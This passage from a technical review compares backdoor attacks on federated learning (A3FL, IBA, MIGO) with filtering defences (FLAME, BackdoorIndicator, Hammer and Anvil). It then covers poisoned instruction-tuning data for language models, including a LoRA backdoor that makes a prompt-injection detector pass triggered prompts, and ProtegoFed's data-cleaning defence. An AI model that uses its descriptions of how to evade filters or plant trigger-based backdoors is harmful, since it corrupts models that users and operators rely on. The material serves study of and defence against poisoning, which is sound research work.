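Dao and colleagues ran A3FL and IBA against FedAvg under the same conditions as the fixed patch, and again observed the model for 300 rounds after the attack.

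| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) | Handwritten characters: ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

On CIFAR-10, A3FL and IBA both lasted as long as the test could measure. But on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, A3FL did slightly worse than an unoptimised patch.

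Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small greyscale images, which leave the attacker less room to optimise the trigger. That explanation fits A3FL better than IBA, which still reached 97.6 per cent. The number of values each attacker can adjust may explain the difference. A3FL's patch has 75 values on CIFAR-10 (5 by 5 pixels in three colours) but only 16 on the characters (4 by 4 pixels in grey). IBA can alter all 784 pixels of a character.

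### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation

On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues observed that the triggers reached an ASR of up to 60 per cent before the attacker had poisoned the model. They conclude that the triggers act as universal adversarial perturbations, changes that push many different images towards the same wrong label in an unmodified model. The fixed patch needed nearly 300 rounds of poisoning to reach about the same ASR.

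IBA's design makes a high starting ASR likely. Its first phase continues until the generator fools a clean classifier 85 per cent of the time, and the final ASR in the original CIFAR-10 test was only about two percentage points higher. The comparison is rough, because the 85 per cent is measured on the attacker's own classifier and ε is at its largest in that phase. The paper's no-attack baseline is only 9.5 per cent, but it was almost certainly measured without a generator trained in this way, since a clean ten-class model would score about that with no trigger. The no-attack figures for PFedBA on CIFAR-10 are also mostly below 10 per cent, although that attack begins by optimising its trigger against a clean model.

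The lifespan is also hard to interpret without a proper baseline. If a trigger succeeds 60 per cent of the time on a clean model and keeps doing so as training continues, the ASR never falls below the 50 per cent threshold, even though the model contains no backdoor.

A control would need a second training run with the same starting weights and the same selection of clients, in which the compromised clients train honestly. Testing the finished trigger on this clean twin would be a start, but it would exaggerate the backdoor's contribution because the attacker fitted that trigger to the poisoned model. An attacker who did not poison anything could still fit a trigger to the clean model, which the server sends to every selected client. The fairer measure is

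gain from poisoning = ASR of the poisoned model with its best trigger − ASR of the clean twin with its best trigger

with the same limits on both triggers. Suppose the poisoned model has an ASR of 97 per cent, and the clean twin has 40 per cent with the same trigger and 60 per cent with one fitted to it. Poisoning then gained the attacker 37 percentage points, not 57. To compare lifespans, the experimenter would stop adjusting both triggers at the end of the attack and follow both models through the later rounds.

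The gain could also be a smaller or fainter trigger at the same ASR, so a full comparison would vary the limits on trigger size and visibility. Total ASR is the right figure if the only question is how often the deployed model can be fooled. When choosing a defence, it also matters how much of that ASR comes from weaknesses the clean model already has, because keeping malicious updates out of the average cannot correct them.

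Some of BackFed's filter tests come close to such a control. On CIFAR-10, the BackdoorIndicator filter caught 99.3 per cent of IBA's malicious updates. About two would get through in a 300-round attack, yet the ASR was 100 per cent. The same filter caught 93.5 per cent of A3FL's updates, and the ASR fell to 17.2 per cent. On this dataset, IBA's generator apparently works with very little poisoning, while A3FL's patch requires much more. The 60 per cent ASR before poisoning may therefore come from IBA, though Dao and colleagues do not say which attack produced it.

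The balance also depends on the task. *BackDFL* (2026) tested IBA in federated learning without a central server, where clients exchange models directly. On CIFAR-10, its ASR exceeded 67 per cent against every defence. The paper attributes this to the classifier's narrow margins between classes, not to the aggregation rules. On traffic signs with IID data, however, six defences held the ASR below 10 per cent. One of them, Multi-Krum, held it to 4.6 per cent, but with non-IID data its ASR rose to 84.1 per cent. IBA's trigger alone evidently has little effect on a clean traffic-sign model, so the high ASR with non-IID data probably comes from poisoned updates that Multi-Krum let through.

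Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that an adversarial example would achieve the same result without poisoning, and this applies especially to IBA on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must insert its changes digitally before the image reaches the classifier, so the attack lacks the main advantage of a natural trigger such as a purple car.

### Coordination, computing time and a code error

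Compromised clients have to agree on a trigger that keeps changing. In A3FL, one of the compromised clients selected in a round optimises the patch and passes it to the others. Dao and colleagues consider this communication a practical drawback. The drawback is small for A3FL, since a patch on CIFAR-10 consists of 75 numbers and a lone compromised client doesn't need to coordinate. When IBA uses several compromised clients, it has to average whole generator networks, and PFedBA optimises its trigger on the combined data of all the compromised clients.

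Computing time is a more serious constraint on a phone. By default, A3FL makes 40 passes over the data to optimise the trigger, while an honest client makes two passes in total. Each of the 40 also runs the images through two models, the global one and the copy that is unlearning the trigger. Dao and colleagues warn that IBA could delay a round, because the client trains its generator until it reaches the required success rate, and a server may reject late updates. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the client can train the generator outside the rounds it takes part in. It would then have to use the last global model it received, which could be thousands of rounds old in a large network.

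A3FL's released code also contained an error that allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 in poisoned images. Dao and colleagues state that valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the attack could use triggers that no real image could contain. They report that correcting the error made the attack significantly less effective, but give no figure. BackFed's 96.9 per cent presumably comes from the corrected version. If so, A3FL still works well on CIFAR-10 when ten of 100 clients are compromised. That result does not confirm the original paper's 99.75 per cent with one compromised client.

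## Filtering suspicious updates before averaging: FLAME and its successors

A3FL and IBA still rely on poisoned updates, which a server can try to discard before averaging if it receives each update separately. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combined such a filter with clipping and noise and reported that this removed backdoors almost completely. In later tests with more skewed data, FLAME missed most poisoned updates and rejected many honest ones. Other filters use different signs of an attack, but none of those tested in the BackFed benchmark lowered IBA's attack success rate (ASR).

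### The four steps of FLAME

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every two clients' models, which is 1 − cos θ for an angle θ between them.
2. It groups the models by these distances with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and treats everything else as outliers. A group must contain more than half of the clients. The server discards the outliers.
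3. It clips each remaining update to S, the median length of all updates in the round, including the discarded ones.
4. It adds the average of the clipped updates to the global model, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = λ · S to every weight.

FLAME's minimum group size addresses a weakness in earlier filters, which always split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. An attacker could defeat them by having some compromised clients send random models. These decoys formed the smaller group, which left the poisoned models in the larger one with the honest models. FLAME allows only one group, so it can treat several different backdoors as outliers at once. The defence requires an honest majority, and in the paper's tests it failed when more than half of the clients were compromised.

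The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues measures the angle between whole models, so scaling an update can change the distances. They argue that an attacker cannot influence the distances this way because scaling does not change an update's direction, but that reasoning applies to the angle between updates. Suppose the global model has length 10, and two updates of length 1 are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine distance between the resulting models is about 0.01. Multiplying one of the updates by ten raises the distance to about 0.30, so a scaled update would stand out in this version of the check.

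The noise is meant to counter poisoned updates that resemble honest ones and pass the earlier steps. The paper sets the noise level with a formula from differential privacy, λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, and calls a sufficiently private model backdoor-free. The formal proof covers only linear models, and noise strong enough for a meaningful privacy guarantee would make a neural network useless. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8, and in the paper's CIFAR-10 network of 2.7 million weights the noise vector would be about 8,000 times as long as a clipped update. Any usable amount of noise is far smaller, so its effect on backdoors has been shown only by experiment.

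### The original results

One experiment shows why FLAME filters and clips updates before adding noise. The model classified network traffic from household devices, and 40 of 100 clients were compromised. Without filtering or clipping, completely removing the backdoor required noise with σ = 0.10, which cut accuracy on the main task to 54.2 per cent. With filtering, σ = 0.01 was enough, and main-task accuracy was 80.5 per cent. With both filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 again removed the backdoor, and main-task accuracy was 100 per cent.

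On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the ASR from 81.9 per cent to zero for constrain-and-scale, from 93.8 to 3.2 per cent for the distributed attack, and from 42.8 to 4.0 per cent for an edge-case attack. With FLAME, main accuracy was five percentage points lower in the edge-case test but slightly higher in the constrain-and-scale test.

In the constrain-and-scale test, every client had a random sample of the images, so honest updates were unusually alike. When Nguyen and colleagues strongly skewed the data, the filter no longer detected the poisoned models. The attack success rate was still zero, which they attribute to stronger noise, but they measured it in a single round near convergence.

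They also tested an attack designed to confuse the filter. Of 200 clients, 80 were compromised, and each of these poisoned a different share of its data, between 5 and 20 per cent, which left no clear gap between malicious and honest models. With the filter alone, the server rejected only honest models, which made the attack easier. Two thirds of the models it accepted were malicious, and the ASR was 100 per cent. Adding clipping and noise reduced the ASR to zero.

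### What other filters look for

DeepSight, by Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), looks for signs of what data a client trained on. The server feeds random inputs to each local model and compares the predictions with those of the global model. It also measures how much the update changed each neuron in the output layer. A client that trains mainly on a backdoor should concentrate its changes on few labels, while benign training usually affects more labels. The server groups clients whose training data seem similar and accepts a group only if enough of its models appear benign.

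FLDetector predicts each client's model from past models and flags clients whose actual models differ strongly from the prediction over several rounds, according to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025). Like FedSurrogate, it therefore needs clients that take part often. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data.

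In Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator*, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own. Before each round, it trains the global model on 800 images unlike the clients' data, with randomly assigned labels. Honest training should quickly erase this backdoor. But Li and Dai, who had earlier designed the Chameleon attack, found that training on one backdoor helps preserve an earlier one with the same target label, so a compromised client should preserve the server's labels for its own target class. The server rejects any returned model that still gives the planted label to more than 95 per cent of the images assigned to any one class.

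*Coward* (2025) objects that neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. If an honest client's model labels nearly all the server's images as frogs, it will exceed the threshold for that class, and the server will reject it. In Li and Dai's main CIFAR-10 tests, the method wrongly flagged 15 to 41 per cent of honest updates. It generally caught far more malicious updates than the five other filters tested, though it caught only 17 per cent in one test with Chameleon.

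### Why a poisoned update looks ordinary

With non-IID data, honest updates point in very different directions, and a poisoned update can lie well within that spread. Suppose a compromised client poisons a share p of each training batch. One training step then changes its model by roughly

u = (1 − p) · h + p · b

where h is the step that clean examples would produce and b is the step that poisoned examples would produce. If h and b are perpendicular and have length 1, poisoning moves the client's step by p · √2. The steps of two honest clients, if they are also perpendicular, lie √2 apart. With 20 poisoned examples in a batch of 64, as in BackFed, p is 0.31. Poisoning therefore moves the step less than a third as far as the distance between two honest clients. Most of the update is still ordinary learning on the main task.

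Compromised clients also share b. In the same example, the cosine similarity between two of their steps is about 0.17, compared with zero for two honest clients. A filter that keeps the densest group of updates may therefore favour the malicious ones.

An attacker can also train more gently. Li and Dai tested FLAME on heavily skewed CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.2), with an attacker who controlled one of the ten clients in each round. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05.

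| Attacker's learning rate | Malicious updates caught (%) | Honest updates rejected (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 13.0 |
| 0.04 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 90.8 |
| 0.025 | 1.6 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 83.0 |

A slightly lower learning rate got most of the malicious updates past the filter. The minimum group size probably explains the high share of rejected honest updates. With ten clients, the accepted group needs at least six members. If it has exactly six and one is malicious, the server rejects four of the nine honest updates, or 44 per cent. The attacker then supplies a sixth of the average instead of a tenth.

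A filter that makes this mistake can be worse than no filter. In another test, the attacker began planting a pixel pattern in round 1,200. The ASR reached 78.3 per cent without a defence, 88.1 per cent with FLAME and 15.5 per cent with BackdoorIndicator.

### An attack that stays among the honest updates

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, designed an attack called MIGO to exploit these weaknesses. It uses natural images as triggers and starts late in training, when the global model changes little from round to round. The compromised client trains on 512 images, 60 per cent of them correctly labelled. Projected gradient descent keeps its model within a distance of 3.0 of the global model. At the end of training, the client shrinks the update further, to a length typical of honest updates, so the backdoor has to build up through many small contributions.

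The attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it estimates their typical length from the lengths of its own updates and how far the global model has moved over the last two rounds. It then multiplies the estimate by a factor tuned to the defence, such as 1.6 for Krum. Against norm clipping, it uses the server's bound instead. DeepSight inspects the output layer, so to evade it the attacker copies that layer from a model it has trained honestly and puts the backdoor in the other layers.

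In the CIFAR-10 tests with defences, three of the ten clients in every round were compromised, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. One backdoor made the model label all dogs as trucks, and another did the same with Southwest Airlines planes. The table gives the highest ASR in any round and the ASR 600 rounds after the attack ended, in per cent.

| Defence | Dogs: highest | Dogs: 600 rounds later | Planes: highest | Planes: 600 rounds later |
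|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 96.6 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 80.6 | 8.2 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| FLAME | 88.6 | 13.1 | 99.0 | 94.6 |
| DeepSight | 71.6 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 93.6 |

Honest clients have many correctly labelled images of dogs, so their training eventually removed most of the dog backdoor under the three filters. That training hardly affected the backdoor for planes, which are rarer.

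For a third backdoor, Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data and had the attacker teach the model to label dogs as cats. The ASR reached 90.8 per cent under both FLAME and DeepSight, but a model that has never seen a dog may well label one as a cat even without poisoning. When another filter, FLShield, excluded the updates of a model-replacement attack with the same goal, the ASR was still 68.6 per cent long after the attack. Most of the apparent success on this task is probably not due to poisoning.

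Assuming three compromised clients in every round favours the attacker. MIGO also worked with fewer, but Neves ran those tests without a filter. When ten of 1,000 clients were compromised and clients were selected at random, the attack reached an ASR of 92.8 per cent on the dogs labelled as trucks after about 30 chances to take part. When only one of 1,000 clients was compromised, it took part about 15 times in 1,000 rounds, and the three backdoors ended with an ASR between 79 and 97 per cent.

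The same paper shows how much damage one filtering mistake can do. FreqFed, which groups updates by their low-frequency components, faced a model-replacement attack with three compromised clients per round. It removed all their updates in 299 of the 300 rounds, but in the remaining round it accepted all three and rejected every honest update. The attackers had tripled the size of their updates, and the ASR for dogs labelled as trucks reached 89.4 per cent.

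### When most alarms are false

A filter's recall is the share of malicious updates that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. Precision depends heavily on how many clients are compromised. Suppose 3 of 100 clients are compromised, and a filter has a recall of 80 per cent and flags 5 per cent of honest clients. On average, it flags 2.4 compromised clients and 4.85 honest ones, so only about a third of the clients it flags are compromised.

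In general,

precision = r · c / (r · c + f · (1 − c))

where c is the share of clients that are compromised, r is the recall and f is the share of honest clients that the filter wrongly flags. With 10 per cent of clients compromised, as in BackFed, the same filter would have a precision of 64 per cent. With 0.1 per cent compromised, its precision would be 1.6 per cent, or about one malicious client in every 63 flagged.

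False alarms do the most harm when the server permanently bans flagged clients or repeatedly excludes the same clients, as Krum did with the one that held the WOW planes.

### Six filters in BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested six filters on CIFAR-10 with random client selection. The table shows results for three of their five attacks, in per cent. RFLBAT compresses the updates to a few dimensions before looking for outliers.

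| Filter | Fixed patch: precision | Fixed patch: recall | Fixed patch: ASR | A3FL: recall | A3FL: ASR | IBA: recall | IBA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | – | 58.2 | – | 96.9 | – | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 | 10.3 | 99.6 | 11.1 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 | 2.7 | 96.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 93.8 | 35.2 | 100.0 |
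| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 | 84.5 | 60.5 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 | 93.5 | 17.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 | 20.0 | 93.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

The precision and recall figures cover only rounds with at least one compromised client. These rounds average about 1.5 compromised clients out of ten, so a server that rejected every update would have about 15 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall.

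FLAME was worse than chance at catching malicious updates. Its precision and recall on the fixed patch imply that it rejected about four updates per round. Four updates picked at random would include about 40 per cent of the malicious ones, but FLAME caught only 11.5 per cent. Because it removed mostly honest updates, the malicious share of the updates being averaged rose from about 15 to 23 per cent. This may explain why the attack success rate was higher with FLAME than without any filter.

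BackdoorIndicator was the only filter to bring A3FL's ASR below 60 per cent, holding it to 17.2 per cent. But its precision against that attack was 12.9 per cent, no better than rejecting every update. It apparently kept the ASR low by discarding nearly all updates in those rounds, including honest ones, and a server that did this would also learn little about the main task. Li and Dai reported much lower false-alarm rates, so the filter may need careful adjustment to each setting.

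Multi-Krum has the best balance of precision and recall, but Dao and colleagues supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round. It rejected exactly that many, so for every malicious update it missed, it also rejected an honest one, which makes its precision equal its recall. It also could not reject any honest updates in a round without an attacker. In Li and Dai's single-attacker CIFAR-10 tests, Multi-Krum rejected about 44 per cent of honest updates and caught less than 1 per cent of malicious ones.

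FLDetector has the same precision (40%) and the same recall (20%) against all five attacks. It would get both figures by flagging five clients, two of which were among the ten compromised ones. Its choice of clients may therefore have had little to do with the attack.

Dao and colleagues write that precision and recall fell to near-random or ineffective levels against A3FL and IBA. Their table does not support this for Multi-Krum, which detected these attacks about as well as it detected the fixed patch. How well the attacks were detected did not match how well the model was protected from them, most clearly for IBA.

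### Why catching IBA's updates did not stop it

An average of one compromised client takes part per round, so compromised clients send about 300 updates in a 300-round attack. Multi-Krum caught 81.8 per cent of IBA's updates and let through about 55, or one every five or six rounds. It let through similar numbers for the other attacks, roughly 51 for the fixed patch and 46 for A3FL. Yet the attack success rate was 12.2 per cent for the fixed patch, 60.5 per cent for A3FL and 100 per cent for IBA.

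Fixed-patch attacks and IBA differ in how much they need to change the model. With a fixed patch, the attacker has to teach the model the trigger from scratch and keep reteaching it as honest clients' updates erase it. IBA's trigger probably works on many images before any poisoning, so a few accepted updates may be enough to complete the backdoor.

### Hammer and Anvil: a filter followed by retraining

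*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most defences fail because they stop only large or only small deviations from honest updates, so an attacker can use the other kind. It defines an attack's deviation, δ, as the distance between the expected malicious update and the expected honest one. Filters and robust aggregation rules stop attacks whose deviation is above a threshold, δ₁. Smaller deviations get through but leave a weaker backdoor, which the server can remove by training the model further on clean data if the deviation is below a second threshold, δ₂.

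If δ₁ is 5 and δ₂ is 3, an attacker can still succeed with a deviation between the two, such as 4. A stricter filter that lowered δ₁ to 2.5 would close this gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences satisfy δ₂ ≥ δ₁ and therefore stop attacks of every size.

They test this against an attacker who knows the server's rule and all its settings, and who sees every honest update before submitting its own. A real client would rarely know so much. They reason, as cryptographers do, that a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

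Against Krum, the attacker mixes the average malicious model with the average honest one and searches for the most malicious mixture that Krum still selects. Against FLAME, it trains its model to minimise

loss = L_class + a · D + b · max(ℓ − ‖u‖, 0)²

Here L_class is the classification loss on clean and poisoned examples, and D is the model's average cosine distance from the honest models in the accepted group. The last term penalises updates shorter than a chosen length ℓ, so that the attacker uses the full length that clipping allows. The constants a and b set the balance between the terms.

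In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one compromised client was enough to defeat Krum, norm clipping or retraining when each was used alone. FLAME failed with two compromised clients, and Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance, failed with four. A defence counted as having failed when the attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent.

The combined defence adds retraining to an existing filter. The server trains the global model for 100 passes over 2,000 clean images, about 4 per cent of the training data, and limits the size of the gradients because training was unstable without a limit. The table shows results, in per cent, for the filters with and without retraining when eight of the 20 clients are compromised.

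| Filter | Alone: ASR | Alone: main accuracy | With retraining: ASR | With retraining: main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3 | 80.1 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 79.9 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3 | 78.6 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

These three combinations also kept the attack success rate between 12 and 38 per cent on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST. Norm clipping with retraining still failed with four compromised clients, so the protection depends on which defences are combined.

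An ASR of 35.5 per cent is a partial success for the attacker, although Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations undefeated. With the same combination, an ordinary patch attack reached only 3.1 per cent. FLAME and retraining also lowered main accuracy by almost ten points, from 84.6 per cent without any defence.

The paper does not prove that the combinations are secure. Experiments support its conjecture that the two thresholds can meet, but the conjecture treats distance as the main measure of an attack's strength. Neurotoxin and the layer attacks suggest that the choice of weights matters too, because two updates that deviate equally can differ in how well the backdoor survives. The attacks tested on the combinations were also designed to get past the filter. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an optimal attack on the filter is also optimal against the combination, but an attacker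 who also simulated the retraining might do better.

The defence also requires an honest majority, and the server needs individual updates and clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The experiments did not include A3FL or IBA. Retraining moves the model towards one trained only on clean data, and IBA's generator is designed to fool such a model before poisoning begins.

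## Language models: poisoned examples in honest clients' data

Krum, FLAME and most other filters discard clients whose updates differ from those of the majority. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case in which every client follows the training procedure, but some have unknowingly collected an attacker's examples from public or crowd-sourced data. When 2 per cent of every client's data was poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70 per cent. The paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but in its tests two of them worked when fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data.

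### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Instruction tuning takes a language model that can already predict text and trains it further on pairs of requests and good answers. In federated instruction tuning, several clients do this together without sharing their examples. The clients are usually companies or institutions, so there are far fewer of them than in a network of phones, and all of them can take part in every round.

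A model such as Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, which would be slow to train and send back and forth. Most systems therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (a / r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and a is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, but at r = 4 its two adapter matrices have only 32,768 between them, or 0.2 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. In each round, the clients train A and B and send them to the server, which averages them.

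Small adapters can still carry backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this in non-federated training. With the adapter, a small model detected prompts that try to manipulate a chatbot, but the backdoor made it pass any such prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard. At rank 16, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an ASR of 100 per cent, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed around 95 per cent. At rank 8, the same number of poisoned examples gave an ASR of 53 per cent, with no loss of clean accuracy. A lower rank may therefore raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, but Zhao and colleagues' backdoor still worked at rank 4.

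### How the examples reach honest clients

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker publishes poisoned examples on public platforms or contributes them to crowd-sourcing projects, and clients collect them with the rest of their data. The attacker doesn't control any client or directly alter any update. Companies that train on their users' conversations are also exposed, because an attacker can be one of those users. The paper cites earlier work that puts the cost of planting such data at no more than 100 dollars.

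In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to play a game in which it would add an invitation to click on a malicious link whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly". ChatGPT then correctly answered a question about the weight of the sun and added the invitation. This was not yet a backdoor, since the model was following an instruction in the same conversation. But a company that collected the second exchange as training data would have a poisoned example, with a trigger in the question and the attacker's text in the answer.

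The experiments used two kinds of trigger, the ordinary word "Firstly" and short letter strings such as "cf" and "tq" that rarely occur in normal text. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the ASR was 94 to 100 per cent for the word and 93 to 98 per cent for the strings. Earlier attacks with common triggers were less effective because honest clients held correctly labelled examples containing those triggers. Trivia questions seldom begin with "Firstly", so there may have been few clean examples to counteract it.

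### The backdoor signal

An honest client with poisoned data sends an update that mixes ordinary and backdoor learning, just as a compromised client does when it poisons part of each batch. Affected clients all learn the same association between trigger and answer, so the backdoor components of their updates point in roughly the same direction and averaging does not cancel them.

Zhao and colleagues measure how much of the global update lies in that direction. They estimate the direction from the difference between the two groups of clients:

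v = (mean update of affected clients − mean update of clean clients) / length of that difference

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) then compares the part of the global update that lies along v with everything else in it:

BSNR = ‖part of the global update along v‖² / ‖rest of the global update‖²

If the global update has length 10 and its part along v has length 3, the ratio is 9 / 91, or about 0.1.

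During training, the ratio rises quickly, peaks and then slowly falls. At first the model answers triggered questions normally, so its loss on the poisoned examples is high and they produce large gradients. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the association fastest. Once the model reliably gives the attacker's answer, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they hardly change the model and affected clients send updates much like everyone else's. A low ratio late in training therefore doesn't mean the backdoor is gone, and a server that starts checking updates at that point may find nothing unusual.

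The peak also depends on ρ, the share of clients that hold poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues predicted that its height would grow in proportion to ρ until ρ reaches one half and then fall, and their measurements roughly followed two straight lines. The peak also came earlier when more clients held poisoned data. A linear relationship between height and ρ is less natural than the paper suggests. If all clients have equal weight, the global update equals the clean clients' mean plus ρ · D · v, where D is the distance between the two groups' means. The ratio uses squared lengths, so if v were perpendicular to the clean mean and D stayed the same, the ratio would grow with ρ² rather than ρ.

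The ratio falls once more than half of the clients are affected because of how it is measured. When nine of ten clients are affected, the clean mean is a single client's update, which is a poor reference. The backdoor keeps getting stronger even as the ratio falls, so the ratio is not a measure of danger. A server cannot use it as an alarm either, because calculating it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data. The ratio is useful for explaining why small amounts of poison at many clients add up.

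### How much poison is enough

Zhao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on two sets of factual questions. Ten clients held IID data, and each made one pass over its data in each of 100 rounds. The table combines two of the experiments.

| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data (%) | Poisoned share of all data (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | under 1 |
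| 4 in 10 | 10 | 4 | above 60 |
| All | 2 | 2 | above 70 |
| All | 6 or more | 6 or more | about 95 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the share of poisoned data rose.

The first row agrees with the results of 2018, when averaging mostly removed the effect of data poisoning by a single client. The next two rows suggest that the distribution of poisoned examples across clients matters as well as their total number. Poisoning 2 per cent of the data at every client worked at least about as well as poisoning 4 per cent of the total data at four clients. One likely reason is that once a client's own model has learned the association, more poisoned examples at that client add little to its update, while examples at another client move that client's update towards the backdoor too.

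Spreading the poisoned examples also means the attacker doesn't have to wait for the server to select a compromised client. If a popular dataset contains the examples, most rounds will include a client that trains on it. Training may then never include the poison-free rounds that gradually erase other backdoors. The poisoned examples stayed in the data throughout these experiments, so the results don't show how long the backdoor would last after they were removed.

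### When the defences fail

The abstract's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective is stronger than the results support. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, the frequency-based filter FreqFed, and FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median. When fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR close to zero and reduced main accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent. With FoundationFL, the ASR rose much as it did without a defence. All three defences failed when most clients held poisoned data.

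Krum and FreqFed were designed for cases where most updates are clean. They handle a poisoned update the same way whether it comes from an attacker or from an honest client with bad data. If most updates carry the backdoor, both rules will tend to keep it, and if all of them do, the server has no clean update to choose.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested that last situation with 25 clients, each with 10 per cent poisoned data. It used four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a whole question rewritten in the style of the Bible. Without a defence, the ASR was above 90 per cent in 13 of the 16 combinations. It stayed above 90 per cent in 12 with Krum and in 13 with FreqFed. On one dataset, however, all five server-side rules cut the ASR of the biblical style from 99 per cent to between 8 and 20 per cent. The paper does not explain this exception.

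The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on where clients get their data. If most of them download the same poisoned collection, defences that compare clients will probably fail. If each client trains mainly on its own customers' conversations, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger and answer at more than half of the organisations to get the same result. It is also uncertain whether Krum and FreqFed would stop a poisoned minority outside these tests, which used IID data that make filtering easier.

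### Larger and newer models

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B both date from 2023 and are small by current standards. *ProtegoFed* tests a wider range of nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-2-70B, each trained on the same question set with 10 per cent poisoned data. Without a defence, the ASR was 80 per cent for the smallest model, 98 per cent for the largest, and between 78 and 99 per cent for the others. Size alone evidently gives no protection, at least up to 70 billion weights.

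Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. In Lelle's non-federated tests, five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 but gave an ASR of 58 per cent on the 7-billion-weight version. By 15 examples, the larger model had reached an ASR of 100 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for the smaller one. This comparison covers only two model sizes and one narrow task.

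The backdoor can also respond to more prompts than the attacker intended. Lelle's smaller model, trained on a reference to one RFC document, responded to references to any RFC document 96 per cent of the time, but to similar citations of other standards only 17 per cent of the time. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B responded to almost any prompt beginning with the word "per". Because that word is so common, ordinary users would be more likely to trigger the backdoor by accident.

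### Removing the examples before training

If every update may carry the backdoor, the place to look for it is in the data, which only the clients can see. *ProtegoFed* gives each client a way to search its own examples with some help from the others. Poisoned examples all teach the model to give the same answer, so they should pull its weights in similar directions. The method runs once, before training:

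1. Each client computes the gradient that each of its examples would produce on one adapter matrix in the model's last layer. It converts these gradients into frequencies and groups similar examples.
2. It sends the server the average of its largest group, which should consist of clean examples.
3. The server groups these averages, discards the outliers and sends back the average of the largest group.
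4. Each client adds this global average to its own examples as an extra point, groups them again and keeps only the examples in the group that contains the point.

The global average matters most for clients whose data are mostly poisoned. Working alone, such a client would keep the poisoned examples because they would form its largest group. In tests where some clients had mostly poisoned data, the method found only about half of the poisoned examples without the global average and nearly all of them with it.

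In the 16 main tests, *ProtegoFed* found 92 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples and reduced the ASR to zero every time. It did the same for all nine models. GraCeFul, a similar method that each client ran alone, also reduced the ASR to zero on one dataset but left it as high as 94 per cent on another. *ProtegoFed* added about 13 seconds to each run, roughly 1 per cent of the training time.

The search also removes clean data. In the hardest of the 16 tests, about a quarter of the removed examples were clean, judging by the published recall of 92 per cent and F1 score of 82.7. But when the data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

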